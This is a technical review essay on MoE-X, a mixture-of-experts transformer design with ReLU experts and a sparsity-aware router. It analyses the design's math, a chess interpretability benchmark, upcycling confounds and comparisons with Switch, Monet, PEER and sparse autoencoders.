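where $W_{\text{enc}}$ stacks all the experts' input matrices and $\Omega(\mathbf{x})$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each expert's gating weight $D$ times. This would be an ordinary ReLU layer if $\Omega$ were fixed. Since it depends on the token, each neuron is a ReLU unit whose gain the router sets, and the gain is zero for most neurons.

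GELU doesn't have this property. For $h = 1$ and a gating weight of 0.5, scaling after GELU gives 0.42, while scaling before it gives 0.35. A layer with GELU experts still satisfies $\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z}$, but its neurons are not GELU units with adjustable gain.

An expert layer with equal gating weights is an ordinary MLP of width $kD$ on all inputs for which the router picks the same $k$ experts. Boix-Adsera (2025) uses this fact in *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, and *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) contains the same observation for ReLU experts. With two experts out of eight, the layer amounts to 28 overlapping MLPs of 4,096 neurons each, apart from the changing gains.

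The layer's output can jump when an input crosses from one of these regions to another. In an ordinary ReLU layer, a neuron's activation rises gradually from zero as the input matches its row more closely. In an expert layer, a small change in the input can activate a new expert, and a neuron in that expert can then go from zero to a high value without passing through weak activations.

### How the router affects a neuron's meaning

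A neuron in an expert layer fires when its row matches the input *and* the router has chosen its expert. Suppose a neuron's row matches both senses of the word "bank", but the router picks its expert only for financial text. The neuron then fires only for the financial sense. An observer would be right to call it monosemantic in the model, although its selectivity depends on both its row and the router.

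The router can also make a neuron a worse detector, because the neuron is inactive whenever its expert doesn't run, even if the feature it detects is present. For example, a neuron might perfectly recognise a white knight on f3 whenever its expert runs. If the router uses all eight experts equally, regardless of whether the knight is there, this expert runs on only a quarter of the positions with the knight. The neuron's recall is then 0.25 and its F1 score is at most 0.4. The score can be higher only if the router sends positions with the knight to that expert more often than chance. Board reconstruction is affected less because it can combine knight neurons from several experts.

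Yang and colleagues calculate their metrics from the scaled vector $\mathbf{z}$, so the gating weight also affects how strongly a neuron seems to fire. A pre-activation of 4 counts as 2.9 if the expert's gating weight is 0.73, but as 1.1 if the weight is 0.27. This makes no difference when the detection threshold is zero, but at higher thresholds the same pre-activation can count as a detection on one token and not on another.

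### Splitting a dense layer into experts

An ordinary MLP can also be split into experts. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) took trained T5 language models, which use ReLU, and sorted the neurons of each MLP into groups of 32 that tend to fire together. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output, so the new layer matches the original exactly if every group runs. If only some groups run, the output is missing the contributions of any active neurons in the others. The paper therefore trained a router to find the groups with the most total activity. With 10 to 30 percent of the MLP weights in use, the models kept over 95 percent of their original performance.

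Unlike MoEfication, MoE-X has no original layer to reproduce. The model trains with the unchosen experts switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without their neurons, and omitting a neuron that would have matched the input is not an error. MoE-X can therefore favor experts with *few* active neurons, which would be a bad choice in MoEfication.

Boix-Adsera's work gives a reason to expect that most of a layer can be switched off without much loss in performance. Suppose each input combines a few directions from a large dictionary, as results with sparse autoencoders suggest, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. He proves that an expert layer can then closely approximate any linear function with one single-neuron expert per direction, running only the experts whose directions are present. In the simplest case, the input is always one of $d$ perpendicular directions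 and the layer has to copy it. An expert layer can do this with one active neuron, while an ordinary MLP needs $d$.

He also trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP of three language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. On the models' real activations, expert layers matched ordinary MLPs while using fewer active weights. On random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, they had no significant advantage, so the benefit depends on how the activations are structured. These results support the general idea of skipping neurons, but the theorem assumes that the router has access to which directions are present and doesn't show that a trained router with eight experts of 2,048 neurons will sort features this way.

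### Why the experts use ReLU

The chess version of MoE-X has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, and about 166 neurons are non-zero on an average token. This is 4 percent of the 4,096 neurons that run and 1 percent of the layer's 16,384. With GELU experts, about 4,091 neurons are non-zero.

ReLU accounts for most of this sparsity and would produce a similar amount without experts. About 92 percent of the neurons that run in the chess model with ReLU and an ordinary router output zero. *BitSparse* (2026) found almost the same share, 93 percent, in Nemotron-H, a language model with 8 billion parameters whose MLPs have no experts and use the square of ReLU. In a much smaller model that it tracked through training, the share of zeros began at about 50 percent, as expected if random rows match an input half the time, and quickly rose to 82 percent. The experts add width, since the other 12,288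 neurons add almost no computation for tokens that don't use them.

The average of 166 does not show how many of the 16,384 neurons ever fire. ReLU neurons can get stuck at zero for every input, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls "the dying ReLU problem". A layer in which every neuron fires on 1 percent of tokens has the same average as one in which a tenth of the neurons fire on 10 percent of tokens and the rest are dead. The second layer is effectively a tenth as wide, so it would be useful to know the share of dead neurons as well as the average.

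ReLU also has a practical disadvantage because most current language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. According to *R-Sparse* (2025), replacing these with ReLU in a trained model harms its performance, and restoring that performance takes extensive further training.

### What the count misses in GELU layers

The contrast between 166 and 4,091 overstates GELU's disadvantage. As *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes, models with GELU or SiLU have no activations that are exactly zero, so nearly every neuron that runs counts as active, whatever the model has learned.

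Many of these activations are tiny. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) reports that setting 40 to 50 percent of activations to zero in models with SiLU causes little loss in accuracy. The effect can be stronger inside expert layers. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) found that most neurons in the chosen experts have negligible values. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) studied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has a shared expert that runs on every token in addition to the experts chosen by the router. With the shared expert intact, keeping fewer than 2 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts preserved the model's performance.

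A fairer comparison is the number of neurons needed to reproduce most of each layer's output. The GELU layer would probably need far fewer than 4,091. So the non-zero count alone doesn't show that ReLU experts are more interpretable. The direct evidence from chess is mixed, since ReLU experts improved board reconstruction but did little for coverage.

Exact zeros have one clear advantage for interpretability. With ReLU experts, about 166 neurons and their activations determine the layer's output on a token exactly. With GELU, a list of the strongest neurons leaves out thousands of small contributions. These may cancel out or add up to something important, and checking requires running the model without them.

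## Choosing experts by expected activation sparsity

An ordinary router learns to choose whichever experts lower the prediction loss, regardless of how many neurons they activate. Yang and colleagues replaced it with one that looks for the experts with the fewest active neurons on each token.

The MoE-X router uses summary statistics of each expert's input weights to estimate how many of its neurons would be non-zero, then selects the two experts with the lowest estimates. Counting exactly would require running every expert, which would compute all the neurons that an expert layer is supposed to skip.

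### Estimating the number of active neurons

An expert's input matrix has $D$ rows, one per neuron, and $d$ columns, one per input dimension. Column $i$ holds the $D$ neurons' weights for the input entry $x_i$. Yang and colleagues treat the weights in each column as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$.

A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of its weights times the input entries. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the pre-activation $h$ has mean and variance

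$$\mu_h = \sum_i \mu_i x_i, \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2$$

A ReLU neuron is active when $h$ is above zero. The probability of this is $\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, where $\Phi(r)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $r$. It is 50 percent at a ratio of 0 and about 16 percent at a ratio of −1. All $D$ neurons have the same distribution under this assumption, so the expected number of active neurons is

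$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{z}\|_0 \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)$$

The router turns this into a score for each expert $j$, and then applies top-k and softmax as an ordinary router does:

$$s_j = -\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\mu_h^{(j)}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_h^{(j)}}\right), \qquad \boldsymbol{\omega} = \text{Softmax}(\text{TopK}(\mathbf{s}))$$

The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of $\Phi$, and the score equals $1 - 2\Phi(\mu_h/\sigma_h)$, which is the expected share of inactive neurons minus the expected share of active ones. An expert scores 1 if none of its neurons are active, 0 if half are, and −1 if all are.

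This router has no weights of its own. The mean $\mu_h$ is the dot product of the token with the average of the expert's rows. Unlike Liu and colleagues' Avg-K router, this router therefore tends to select experts whose average row points away from the token.

MoE-X starts training from the weights of a trained dense model. If all eight experts start as exact copies, which is the usual practice, they have identical scores on every token because the router is tied to the experts. The paper doesn't explain how the experts come to differ.

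### Two experts and one token

Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = (1, 2)$ and two experts have 2,048 neurons each. Expert A has weight means of (−0.3, −0.1) and variances of (0.04, 0.09). Its mean pre-activation is −0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.5, and its variance is 0.04 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 0.40. Expert B has means of (0.1, −0.2) and variances of (0.04, 0.01).

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pre-activation, $\mu_h$ | −0.5 | −0.3 |
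| Variance, $\sigma_h^2$ | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Ratio, $\mu_h/\sigma_h$ | −0.79 | −1.06 |
| Expected active neurons | 440 | 296 |
| Score | 0.571 | 0.711 |
| Gating weight | 0.465 | 0.535 |

Expert B ranks first even though A has the lower mean. A's pre-activations vary more from neuron to neuron, so more of them are above zero.

### Computing cost

For $N$ tokens and $M$ experts, the computation for an ordinary router grows as $NMd$, and the computation for running every expert to count its active neurons grows as $NMDd$. The MoE-X router calculates the column statistics once per batch and then takes dot products for each token, so its computation grows as $(N+D)Md$.

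Each expert needs two dot products per token, one for the mean and one for the variance, so the router does roughly twice the computation of an ordinary one. That is still about a thousandth of the computation needed to count directly. For a chess training batch of 100 games of up to 1,023 characters, or about 102,000 tokens, and with $D = 2{,}048$, the column statistics add only a few percent to the computation for the dot products. The weights are fixed after training, so one can store the column statistics.

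### Nearly equal gating weights

MoE-X scores lie between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2. Softmax turns a difference of 2 into gating weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the second expert gets at least 12 percent of the weight even if it is useless for the token. An ordinary router can produce scores of any size, so it can give one expert almost all the weight.

In practice the weights are probably much closer together. In the chess model, about 4 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts are active. If one expert has 2 percent active and the other has 6 percent, their scores are 0.96 and 0.88, and their gating weights are 0.52 and 0.48. The router then affects the output almost entirely through which experts it picks. This makes the neurons slightly easier to interpret, because the gating weight hardly changes how strongly a neuron seems to fire.

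### How accurate the estimate is

The mean $\mu_h$ is exact for any weights, since the average of the neurons' dot products with the token equals the token's dot product with the average row. The variance is only approximate. The true variance over an expert's neurons is

$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<k} C_{ik}\, x_i x_k$$

where $C_{ik}$ is the covariance between the weights in columns $i$ and $k$. It is positive if neurons with a high weight on one input dimension tend to have a high weight on the other. The router leaves out this second sum.

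Ignoring the correlation between columns can change the ranking. If the two columns of expert A have a correlation of −0.8, its expected number of active neurons falls from 440 to about 280, fewer than B's 296. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance rises from 0.40 to 0.59 and the expected number to about 528. Random weights have little correlation, but training creates it, for example when many neurons in an expert detect related features and their rows therefore have similar patterns of weights.

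The bell curve itself may be a worse approximation. Suppose an expert is close to the ideal of readable neurons, with 5 percent of its neurons matching the token strongly, at a pre-activation of 3, and the other 95 percent slightly below zero, at −0.2. About 102 neurons are active, but the pre-activations have a mean of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so the formula gives about 977. The few strong matches raise the mean and widen the spread, and both changes increase the formula's estimate even though the expert is sparse.

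Despite these problems, the estimate seems to work well on trained models. Yang and colleagues compared the gating scores with the number of active neurons in each expert across 5,000 sentences and found a correlation stronger than −0.95. The scores of an ordinary router often failed to track this number, since ordinary routers are not trained to do so.

The correlation is good evidence that the approximations don't ruin the estimate, but it may overstate how well the router chooses experts for individual tokens. If some experts have few active neurons on nearly every token and others have many, the correlation over all the data can be high even when the router ranks the experts poorly for a given token. It would help to know how often the two chosen experts are the two sparsest of the eight.

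### A missing square root

Yang and colleagues' formulas for implementing the router don't quite match their derivation. For each column, they compute the variance of the weights and multiply it by the square of the corresponding input entry, then add up the products. The sum is $\sigma_h^2$, but they call it $\sigma_h$ and divide by it without taking the square root.

In the example, omitting the square root changes the ratios to −1.25 for A and −3.75 for B. B still ranks first, but its expected number of active neurons drops from 296 to less than one. The ranking can change if there is a third expert, C, with a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 0.02. C's correct ratio is −0.71, which gives about 491 active neurons and ranks it last. Omitting the square root changes its ratio to −5 and moves it to first place.

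The printed version also depends on the magnitude of the input vector. Doubling $\mathbf{x}$ halves the printed ratio but leaves the correct one unchanged, because it doubles every pre-activation without switching any ReLU neuron on or off.

This may be a slip in the text, since the derivation in the paper's appendix uses the standard deviation throughout. Yang and colleagues have not corrected it in the preprint, which has only one version, from March 2025. The paper's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face doesn't link to a model from them that could settle the matter. The strong correlation with true sparsity doesn't rule out the printed formula, because the two formulas rank experts in the same order if the experts have similar variances.

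### Training the experts through the router

In MoE-X, the router calculates its scores from the experts' input weights, so backpropagation changes those weights both through the neurons' activations, as usual, and through the gating weights. Yang and colleagues argue that the gradient through the gating weights makes the experts sparser. If a larger gating weight for some expert would improve the prediction, training can provide it only by raising that expert's score, which means reducing its expected number of active neurons.

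Lowering $\mu_h$ is one way to raise the score. It moves every row in the expert slightly away from the token, so all the expert's neurons need a stronger match to fire. This resembles the negative starting bias that led Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks to monosemantic solutions, except that the size of the effect depends on the token.

But the gating weights of the two chosen experts add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. The prediction loss therefore pushes their scores in opposite directions by equal amounts. On each token, the gating route makes the more helpful expert sparser and the less helpful one denser. It may still make the experts sparser overall, but this doesn't follow from the argument.

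The load-balancing loss has a similar side effect. In an ordinary expert layer, it corrects overuse of an expert mainly by changing the router's matrix. MoE-X has no such matrix, so the loss has to change the expert's input weights. It lowers an overused expert's score by making more of its neurons active, and raises a neglected expert's score by making fewer active.

Yang and colleagues support their argument with the drop in active neurons from about 313 with an ordinary router to about 166 with theirs. Some of this large drop would occur even if the router had no effect on the experts' weights, because it picks the sparsest experts available. Comparing their model with an otherwise identical one in which no gradient flows through the router's scores would separate the effect of selection from that of training.

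### Whether the sparsest expert is the most relevant

The highest possible score goes to an expert with no active neurons, whose output is zero. This is an odd way to choose an expert, because if a neuron's activation measures how well the token matches its template, few active neurons means the token matches few of the expert's templates.

Expert B, the router's first choice in the example, has fewer active neurons than A, and they are also weaker. Under the Gaussian assumption, the average active neuron has a value of about 0.36 in A and 0.14 in B. The activations sum to about 158 in A and 43 in B, so B has much less to contribute.

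In a summary for general readers, Yang and colleagues say that the system sends each input to the one or two most relevant experts, and that the router picks highly selective experts. But a selective expert is not relevant to every token. For example, an expert whose neurons respond only to castling would have many active neurons when a player castles and almost none otherwise, so a router that favors experts with few active neurons would choose it for every move except castling.

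A better argument for the router is that a sparse expert may have a few neurons that match the token strongly, while the rest are well below zero. Such an expert is both sparse and relevant, which is desirable for interpretability. But the router has only a mean and an approximate variance for each expert, and these are not enough to distinguish this expert from one in which a few neurons are barely above zero.

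Training can make up for some of this. The prediction loss trains the chosen experts on the tokens they receive, so an expert that is of little use at first can learn to make its few active neurons useful. For this to work, the router mainly has to send similar tokens to the same experts consistently. *Autonomy-of-Experts Models* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) mentions several systems that don't measure relevance at all and assign tokens to experts by a fixed rule, such as the text's language or a hash (an arbitrary but repeatable code for each token).

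Load balancing is meant to stop the router from choosing an expert for every token just because its neurons are inactive, but it is weak in the most extreme cases because the error function flattens out at both ends. At a ratio of −4, a small change in the ratio moves the score over 600 times less than at −1.74, the ratio at which 4 percent of neurons are active. An inactive ReLU neuron also can't learn from the prediction loss through its own activation. An expert with no active neurons could therefore remain one of the two chosen experts for a long time. MoE-X predicts chess moves about as well as an ordinary expert model, so the two chosen experts must together contribute something useful, but it would be worth checking how the active neurons are divided between them.

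### Choosing the most active experts instead

Two months before MoE-X, Lv and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite rule. They argue that an ordinary router chooses experts without information about what they compute, so it can send a token to the wrong expert, which then has to adapt to tokens outside its specialty. In their design, *Autonomy-of-Experts*, every expert begins to process the token, and only those whose internal activations have the largest $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared activations) continue.

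In one test of this idea, the routers were removed from two trained models and experts were chosen by activation norm, without any retraining. The norm was measured at five different points inside the experts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the accuracy of Mixtral 8×7B fell only from 70.4 to 66.7 percent at the best of these points, while that of Phi-3.5-MoE fell from 78.2 to 38.0 percent. Large activations therefore indicated the right experts quite well in one model and poorly in the other, and the best place to measure them differed between models and tasks.

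Lv and colleagues therefore trained new models with the rule built in. To save computation, each expert first compresses the token into a short vector, and the norm of this vector determines whether the expert continues. In models with 732 million parameters, 247 million of them active, an ordinary router with a balancing loss averaged 43.7 percent accuracy on eight tasks, while the Autonomy-of-Experts versions averaged between 43.8 and 44.5 percent. These differences are small, but the norm rule also did slightly better with two other methods of selecting experts.

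The extra computation becomes a problem with more experts, because every expert has to do some work on every token. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that, with 64 experts and 3 billion parameters, Autonomy-of-Experts needed 1.6 times the training hours and 1.3 times the memory of an ordinary expert model. They went back to an ordinary router and added a loss that uses each router row as a stand-in for the tokens it attracts. The loss is zero if each expert has a larger activation norm on its own row than on any other row, and each row produces a larger norm in its own expert than in any other expert. This added less than 1 percent to training time. In a model with 15 billion parameters, it raised the MMLU score from 63.5 to 64.6.

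*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also uses the activation norm but gives each expert a learned threshold. An expert runs if its weighted norm exceeds the threshold, so the layer needs no top-k selection or softmax.

Choosing by norm would reverse the ranking in the example and put expert A first, because the norm of the pre-activations is about 36 for A and 19 for B. The two rules can also agree. An expert with one neuron at 10 has a larger norm and fewer active neurons than an expert with a hundred neurons at 0.5. If the norm includes negative pre-activations, both rules can also favor an expert when nearly all of its neurons fail to match the token. With a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, such an expert has a norm of about 49 and only 13 active neurons, so both rules would prefer it to A and B.

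The evidence for the norm rule comes from prediction accuracy, and Lv and colleagues did not test whether individual neurons were interpretable. The most active experts may be best for prediction while the sparsest are easier to interpret. Neither Lv and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues compared the two rules in the same model.

### What the router adds to ReLU

Yang and colleagues tested the router and the ReLU experts separately, in chess models that run two of eight experts per token:

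| Experts | Router | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU and the router together raise board reconstruction by 0.106. ReLU alone raises it by 0.095, about 90 percent of the total. The router adds 0.011 when the experts use ReLU and 0.006 when they use GELU.

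Using ReLU experts and the sparsity-based router together raises coverage by only 0.004, and neither change raises it alone. The router lowers coverage by 0.020 with GELU experts and raises it by 0.010 with ReLU experts. This difference may arise because choosing experts with fewer positive pre-activations leaves nearly as many GELU neurons active as before.

Yang and colleagues conclude that adding the router to ReLU experts further improves interpretability. The scores are consistent with this, but the table has only one score for each combination and no measure of how much scores vary between training runs. The gains of 0.010 and 0.011 are smaller than those from training a dense model for longer and could easily be due to chance.

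The small gains are also surprising if sparsity itself makes neurons readable, since the router cuts the number of active neurons nearly in half. Perhaps ReLU had already removed most of the interference between features, or perhaps the router removed some useful activations along with the spurious ones. Even so, the router helps someone trying to explain one prediction by leaving fewer neurons to examine, with no loss on either metric.

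A simple control would be to reverse the sign of the score, so that the router picks the ReLU experts with the *most* active neurons. If coverage and reconstruction stayed about the same, the small gains would have little to do with choosing sparse experts. If coverage and reconstruction fell well below the ordinary router's scores, that would be much better evidence that the choice matters.

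## MoE-X on chess

The separate tests of the router and the ReLU experts show what each adds to an ordinary expert model. To compare the complete design with other architectures, Yang and colleagues trained nine eight-layer chess models on the same 16 million Lichess games. Several of the nine use architectures that other researchers had proposed as easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer.

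### The models and their scores

Yang and colleagues matched the models by active parameters. The dense models have 4,096 hidden neurons per layer. MoE-X has eight experts of 2,048 neurons and runs two of them for each character, so it also computes 4,096 neurons but stores 16,384.

The four dense models use GELU, ReLU, SoLU and GEGLU activations, respectively. GEGLU passes one linear function of the input through GELU and multiplies the result by a second linear function. Switch is an ordinary expert model of the same size as MoE-X, with GELU experts and a learned router. PEER, from *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), retrieves a few experts for each token from a very large pool of single-neuron experts. Monet, from *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), assembles 262,144 experts per layer from a much smaller stock of half-experts. Monet-HD pairs input halves with output halves, and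 Monet-VD pairs left halves with right halves.

| Model | Board reconstruction | Coverage | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.211 |
| Switch | 0.734 | 0.424 | 0.212 |
| GELU | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.213 |
| ReLU | 0.581 | 0.312 | 0.215 |
| Monet-HD | 0.528 | 0.312 | 0.210 |
| Monet-VD | 0.482 | 0.283 | 0.212 |
| PEER | 0.426 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| GEGLU | 0.394 | 0.255 | 0.209 |
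| SoLU | 0.343 | 0.306 | 0.216 |

MoE-X has the highest coverage and by far the highest board reconstruction score. It predicts the next character about as well as the other models, with all nine losses within about 3 percent of one another. GEGLU predicts best but has the lowest coverage, so a lower loss doesn't correspond to more interpretable neurons here.

Suppose 20 pieces are away from their starting squares and 95 percent of the pieces in the predicted board are correct. The GELU model's board reconstruction score then corresponds to finding about 9 of the 20 pieces, Switch's to about 12 and MoE-X's to about 15.

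MoE-X improves coverage by 0.072 over the GELU model, but Switch already improves it by 0.068. Both expert models have four times as many neurons as the GELU model, and coverage uses only the best neuron for each fact, so some of this gain could come from the extra neurons alone. Board reconstruction is better evidence for MoE-X. Switch improves it by 0.126 over the GELU model, and MoE-X improves it by another 0.106 with the same number of neurons as Switch.

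MoE-X did not beat the wide dense model from the first chess study, which reached a coverage of 0.53 with 8,192 neurons per layer, half as many as MoE-X stores. MoE-X should have done better if a wide, sparse layer were all that mattered. The router may be part of the reason it didn't, because a MoE-X neuron can't fire on positions where its expert doesn't run. The dense model also uses about 75 million weights on each character, compared with 42 million for MoE-X, so it would be fairer to compare it with a MoE-X model that runs four experts.

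### Other activation functions

The dense ReLU model scores lower than the GELU model, by 0.044 on coverage and 0.027 on reconstruction, although it has far fewer active neurons and so should be more interpretable on Yang and colleagues' account. If these gaps are real, activation sparsity made the dense model's neurons slightly worse. If they are instead chance differences between training runs, many other gaps in the table could be chance too, including the 0.004 coverage gap between Switch and MoE-X. In the ablation, ReLU raised the reconstruction score of expert models by about 0.1, so its effect may depend on the rest of the architecture.

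GEGLU's low scores may be partly due to the metrics. Karvonen and colleagues designed them for SAE features, which are never negative, but a GEGLU neuron can have large activations of either sign. If a neuron is strongly negative whenever there is a white knight on f3, it affects the model's output as much as a strongly positive neuron would, but the metrics count it as off.

This excuse doesn't cover the features that SoLU represents with positive activations. Its low scores fit the warning by Elhage and colleagues that SoLU may hide some features in weak activations, which count at the low thresholds where coverage usually works best. A neuron that responds to one feature when strongly active but to several when weakly active could have satisfied the human judges in Elhage and colleagues' study and still do badly on chess.

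### Why Monet and PEER score low

Yang and colleagues suggest that Monet scores poorly because of *product keys*, the method it uses to handle so many experts. Monet doesn't score 262,144 experts one by one. It has 512 halves of each kind, and it scores the two kinds separately. The gating weight of the expert made from halves $i$ and $j$ is the product of the two halves' weights:

$$g_{ij} = g^1_i\, g^2_j$$

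Suppose the first router gives two halves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the second gives 0.7 and 0.3. The four experts then have weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. If only experts (1,1) and (2,2) were needed, the model would still get (1,2) and (2,1) as well. An independent exposition of the design, also titled *Monet*, describes this problem and notes that Monet reduces it by using several pairs of routers at once.

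PEER has a similar restriction. It adds the two scores instead of multiplying them, so the scores of (1,1) and (2,2) always have the same total as those of (1,2) and (2,1). Experts (1,1) and (2,2) therefore can't both score higher than the other two, so a single PEER router can't select exactly that pair.

Yang and colleagues argue that product keys keep experts from functioning independently, which they consider necessary for interpretability. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One could test it by keeping PEER's single-neuron experts and giving each its own independent routing score, which should be computationally feasible in a chess model of this size. If the interpretability scores stayed low, product keys would not be the explanation.

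Another possibility is that the chess metrics test a different claim from the one Park and colleagues made. They claim that Monet's *experts* are monosemantic, and their evidence is about when the routers choose an expert. For example, one expert has its highest gating weights on names of U.S. states, and another on chemical formulas. They also took a Monet model trained on code and removed all the experts that specialised in Python. The share of Python problems that the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while its average for five other programming languages fell by 1.1.

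Yang and colleagues score hidden neurons instead. In Monet-HD, 512 experts share each input half, so that half's neurons can fire for many unrelated inputs even if each expert runs in only one kind of situation. The MoE-X paper doesn't explain how it assigned these shared neurons to a single hidden vector, so the test's fairness is hard to judge. A chess test of the gating weights would test Park and colleagues' claim more directly.

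Their evidence has gaps too. As the exposition *Monet* points out, they don't measure how many experts have a clear meaning, so the examples may be the best ones. The experiments that remove experts cover large groups and broad topics, so they don't show what a single expert represents. *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a design that builds on PEER and Monet, finds that groups of experts specialise in domains such as code and biomedical text, but acknowledges that it has not yet shown that individual experts are monosemantic.

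### Upcycling

Yang and colleagues did not train MoE-X from random weights. They used *upcycling*, a method that Komatsuzaki et al. (2023), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced to reuse the computation already spent on a dense model. One copies the trained model's MLP into every expert, adds a router and continues training. As *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains, the new model can start with exactly the same outputs as the old one if softmax comes after top-k. The gating weights of the chosen experts then add up to 1, and with identical experts

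$$\sum_j \omega_j f(\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x})\sum_j \omega_j = f(\mathbf{x})$$

The experts usually diverge because the router sends them different tokens. Komatsuzaki et al. upcycled language and image models using about half the computation needed to train the dense originals. The upcycled models outperformed both the originals and mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch with as much computation as the originals.

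Yang and colleagues upcycled because each expert sees only part of the training data. With two of eight experts running, an expert gets about a quarter of the characters, so 60,000 training steps are worth about 15,000 to it. They consider it unfair to compare such an undertrained expert with a dense model. To measure the effect, they also trained MoE-X from scratch and gave the dense GELU model extra training to match the upcycled one:

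| Training | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, upcycled | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Upcycling accounts for most of MoE-X's lead in board reconstruction. Trained from scratch, MoE-X scores 0.049 higher than the first dense model, and upcycling adds 0.183. The dense model with extra training scores slightly higher than MoE-X trained from scratch on reconstruction, but not on coverage.

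The fairest dense baseline for the upcycled model is the one with extra training, since both were trained for the same total number of steps. MoE-X scores higher than this baseline by 0.051 on coverage and 0.166 on reconstruction. The reconstruction gap is still large, but it is about 30 percent smaller than in the main comparison, which uses the dense model without extra training.

### Whether the other expert models had the same start

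The paper mentions upcycling only for MoE-X. If Switch was trained from scratch, the main table compares it with an upcycled model. Of the two models trained from scratch, Switch would then score higher on both metrics (0.424 and 0.734, against 0.398 and 0.657 for MoE-X without upcycling), and there would be no evidence that ReLU experts and the new router improve on an ordinary expert model.

Switch was probably upcycled too, judging by the ablation. The version with GELU experts and an ordinary router has exactly the same scores as Switch, and the version with both changes has exactly the same scores as the upcycled MoE-X. An ablation should change only the parts it is testing, so all four versions should have started in the same way. But this is an inference from how people normally run ablations, because Yang and colleagues don't say whether Switch was upcycled.

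Monet and PEER were probably trained from scratch, because their experts aren't shaped like an ordinary MLP and there is no obvious way to copy one into them. When MoE-X is trained from scratch, it still beats Monet-HD by 0.086 on coverage and 0.129 on reconstruction. The reconstruction gap in the main table is larger, at 0.312.

It is also unclear which dense model supplied MoE-X's weights. The dense baseline has 4,096 neurons per layer and each expert has 2,048, so the experts can't be full copies of its MLP. Yang and colleagues may have used a smaller dense model, or given each expert half of the baseline's neurons. They don't state whether the dense model they used had ReLU, as the experts do, or GELU.

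### How copying could raise the scores

Undertraining may explain why MoE-X does worse from scratch, but upcycling could also help by copying the dense model's neurons into every expert, a benefit that has little to do with width. If the dense model has a good neuron for a white knight on f3, all eight experts have a copy after upcycling, so a knight neuron is available whichever two experts run. In a model trained from scratch, perhaps only one expert learns such a neuron, and the model has no clean signal for the knight when the router picks other experts.

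The copies would raise board reconstruction because it needs only one precise neuron to fire. The knight could therefore count as found on nearly every position, even if training later made the eight neurons slightly different. Coverage would rise less because it scores each neuron separately, and a single copy still misses the positions on which its expert doesn't run. This matches the results, in which upcycling raised reconstruction by 0.183 and coverage by only 0.030.

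If this is right, many of the upcycled layer's 16,384 neurons would be variants of the same features, and the layer would represent fewer distinct features than its width suggests. The argument for width was that a larger layer has room for more of them. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) gives some reason to expect this duplication, because it reports that simply copying the MLP makes it difficult for experts to specialise. It therefore re-initialises part of the weights. Comparing each neuron's input weights with those of neurons in other experts would show how many near-copies remain.

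Yang and colleagues do offer some evidence that the experts have separated. They plotted every neuron's input weights using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that similar points are close together. In MoE-X, the neurons of four of the eight experts formed clusters, while those of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model did not. The researchers interpret the clusters as topics.

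However, the plot doesn't show what the topics are, and the router could produce clusters that don't correspond to topics. The router's gradient shifts all the rows of an expert in the same direction, as the previous section explained, so those rows will tend to be close together even if they detect unrelated things. Checking which board facts the neurons in each cluster detect would show whether the cluster reflects a topic or only this common shift.

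### The comparison with a sparse autoencoder

Yang and colleagues claim in the abstract of the published paper that MoE-X is more interpretable than SAE-based approaches. Their evidence for chess is a plot of interpretability against model size, where they say MoE-X beats an SAE with 4,096 features "with the same total parameters".

The main table doesn't support the claim about coverage. MoE-X scored 0.428, while Yang and colleagues' own SAE scored 0.45 with a quarter as many features. MoE-X might still score higher on reconstruction, but the paper reports the SAE's reconstruction only in the plot.

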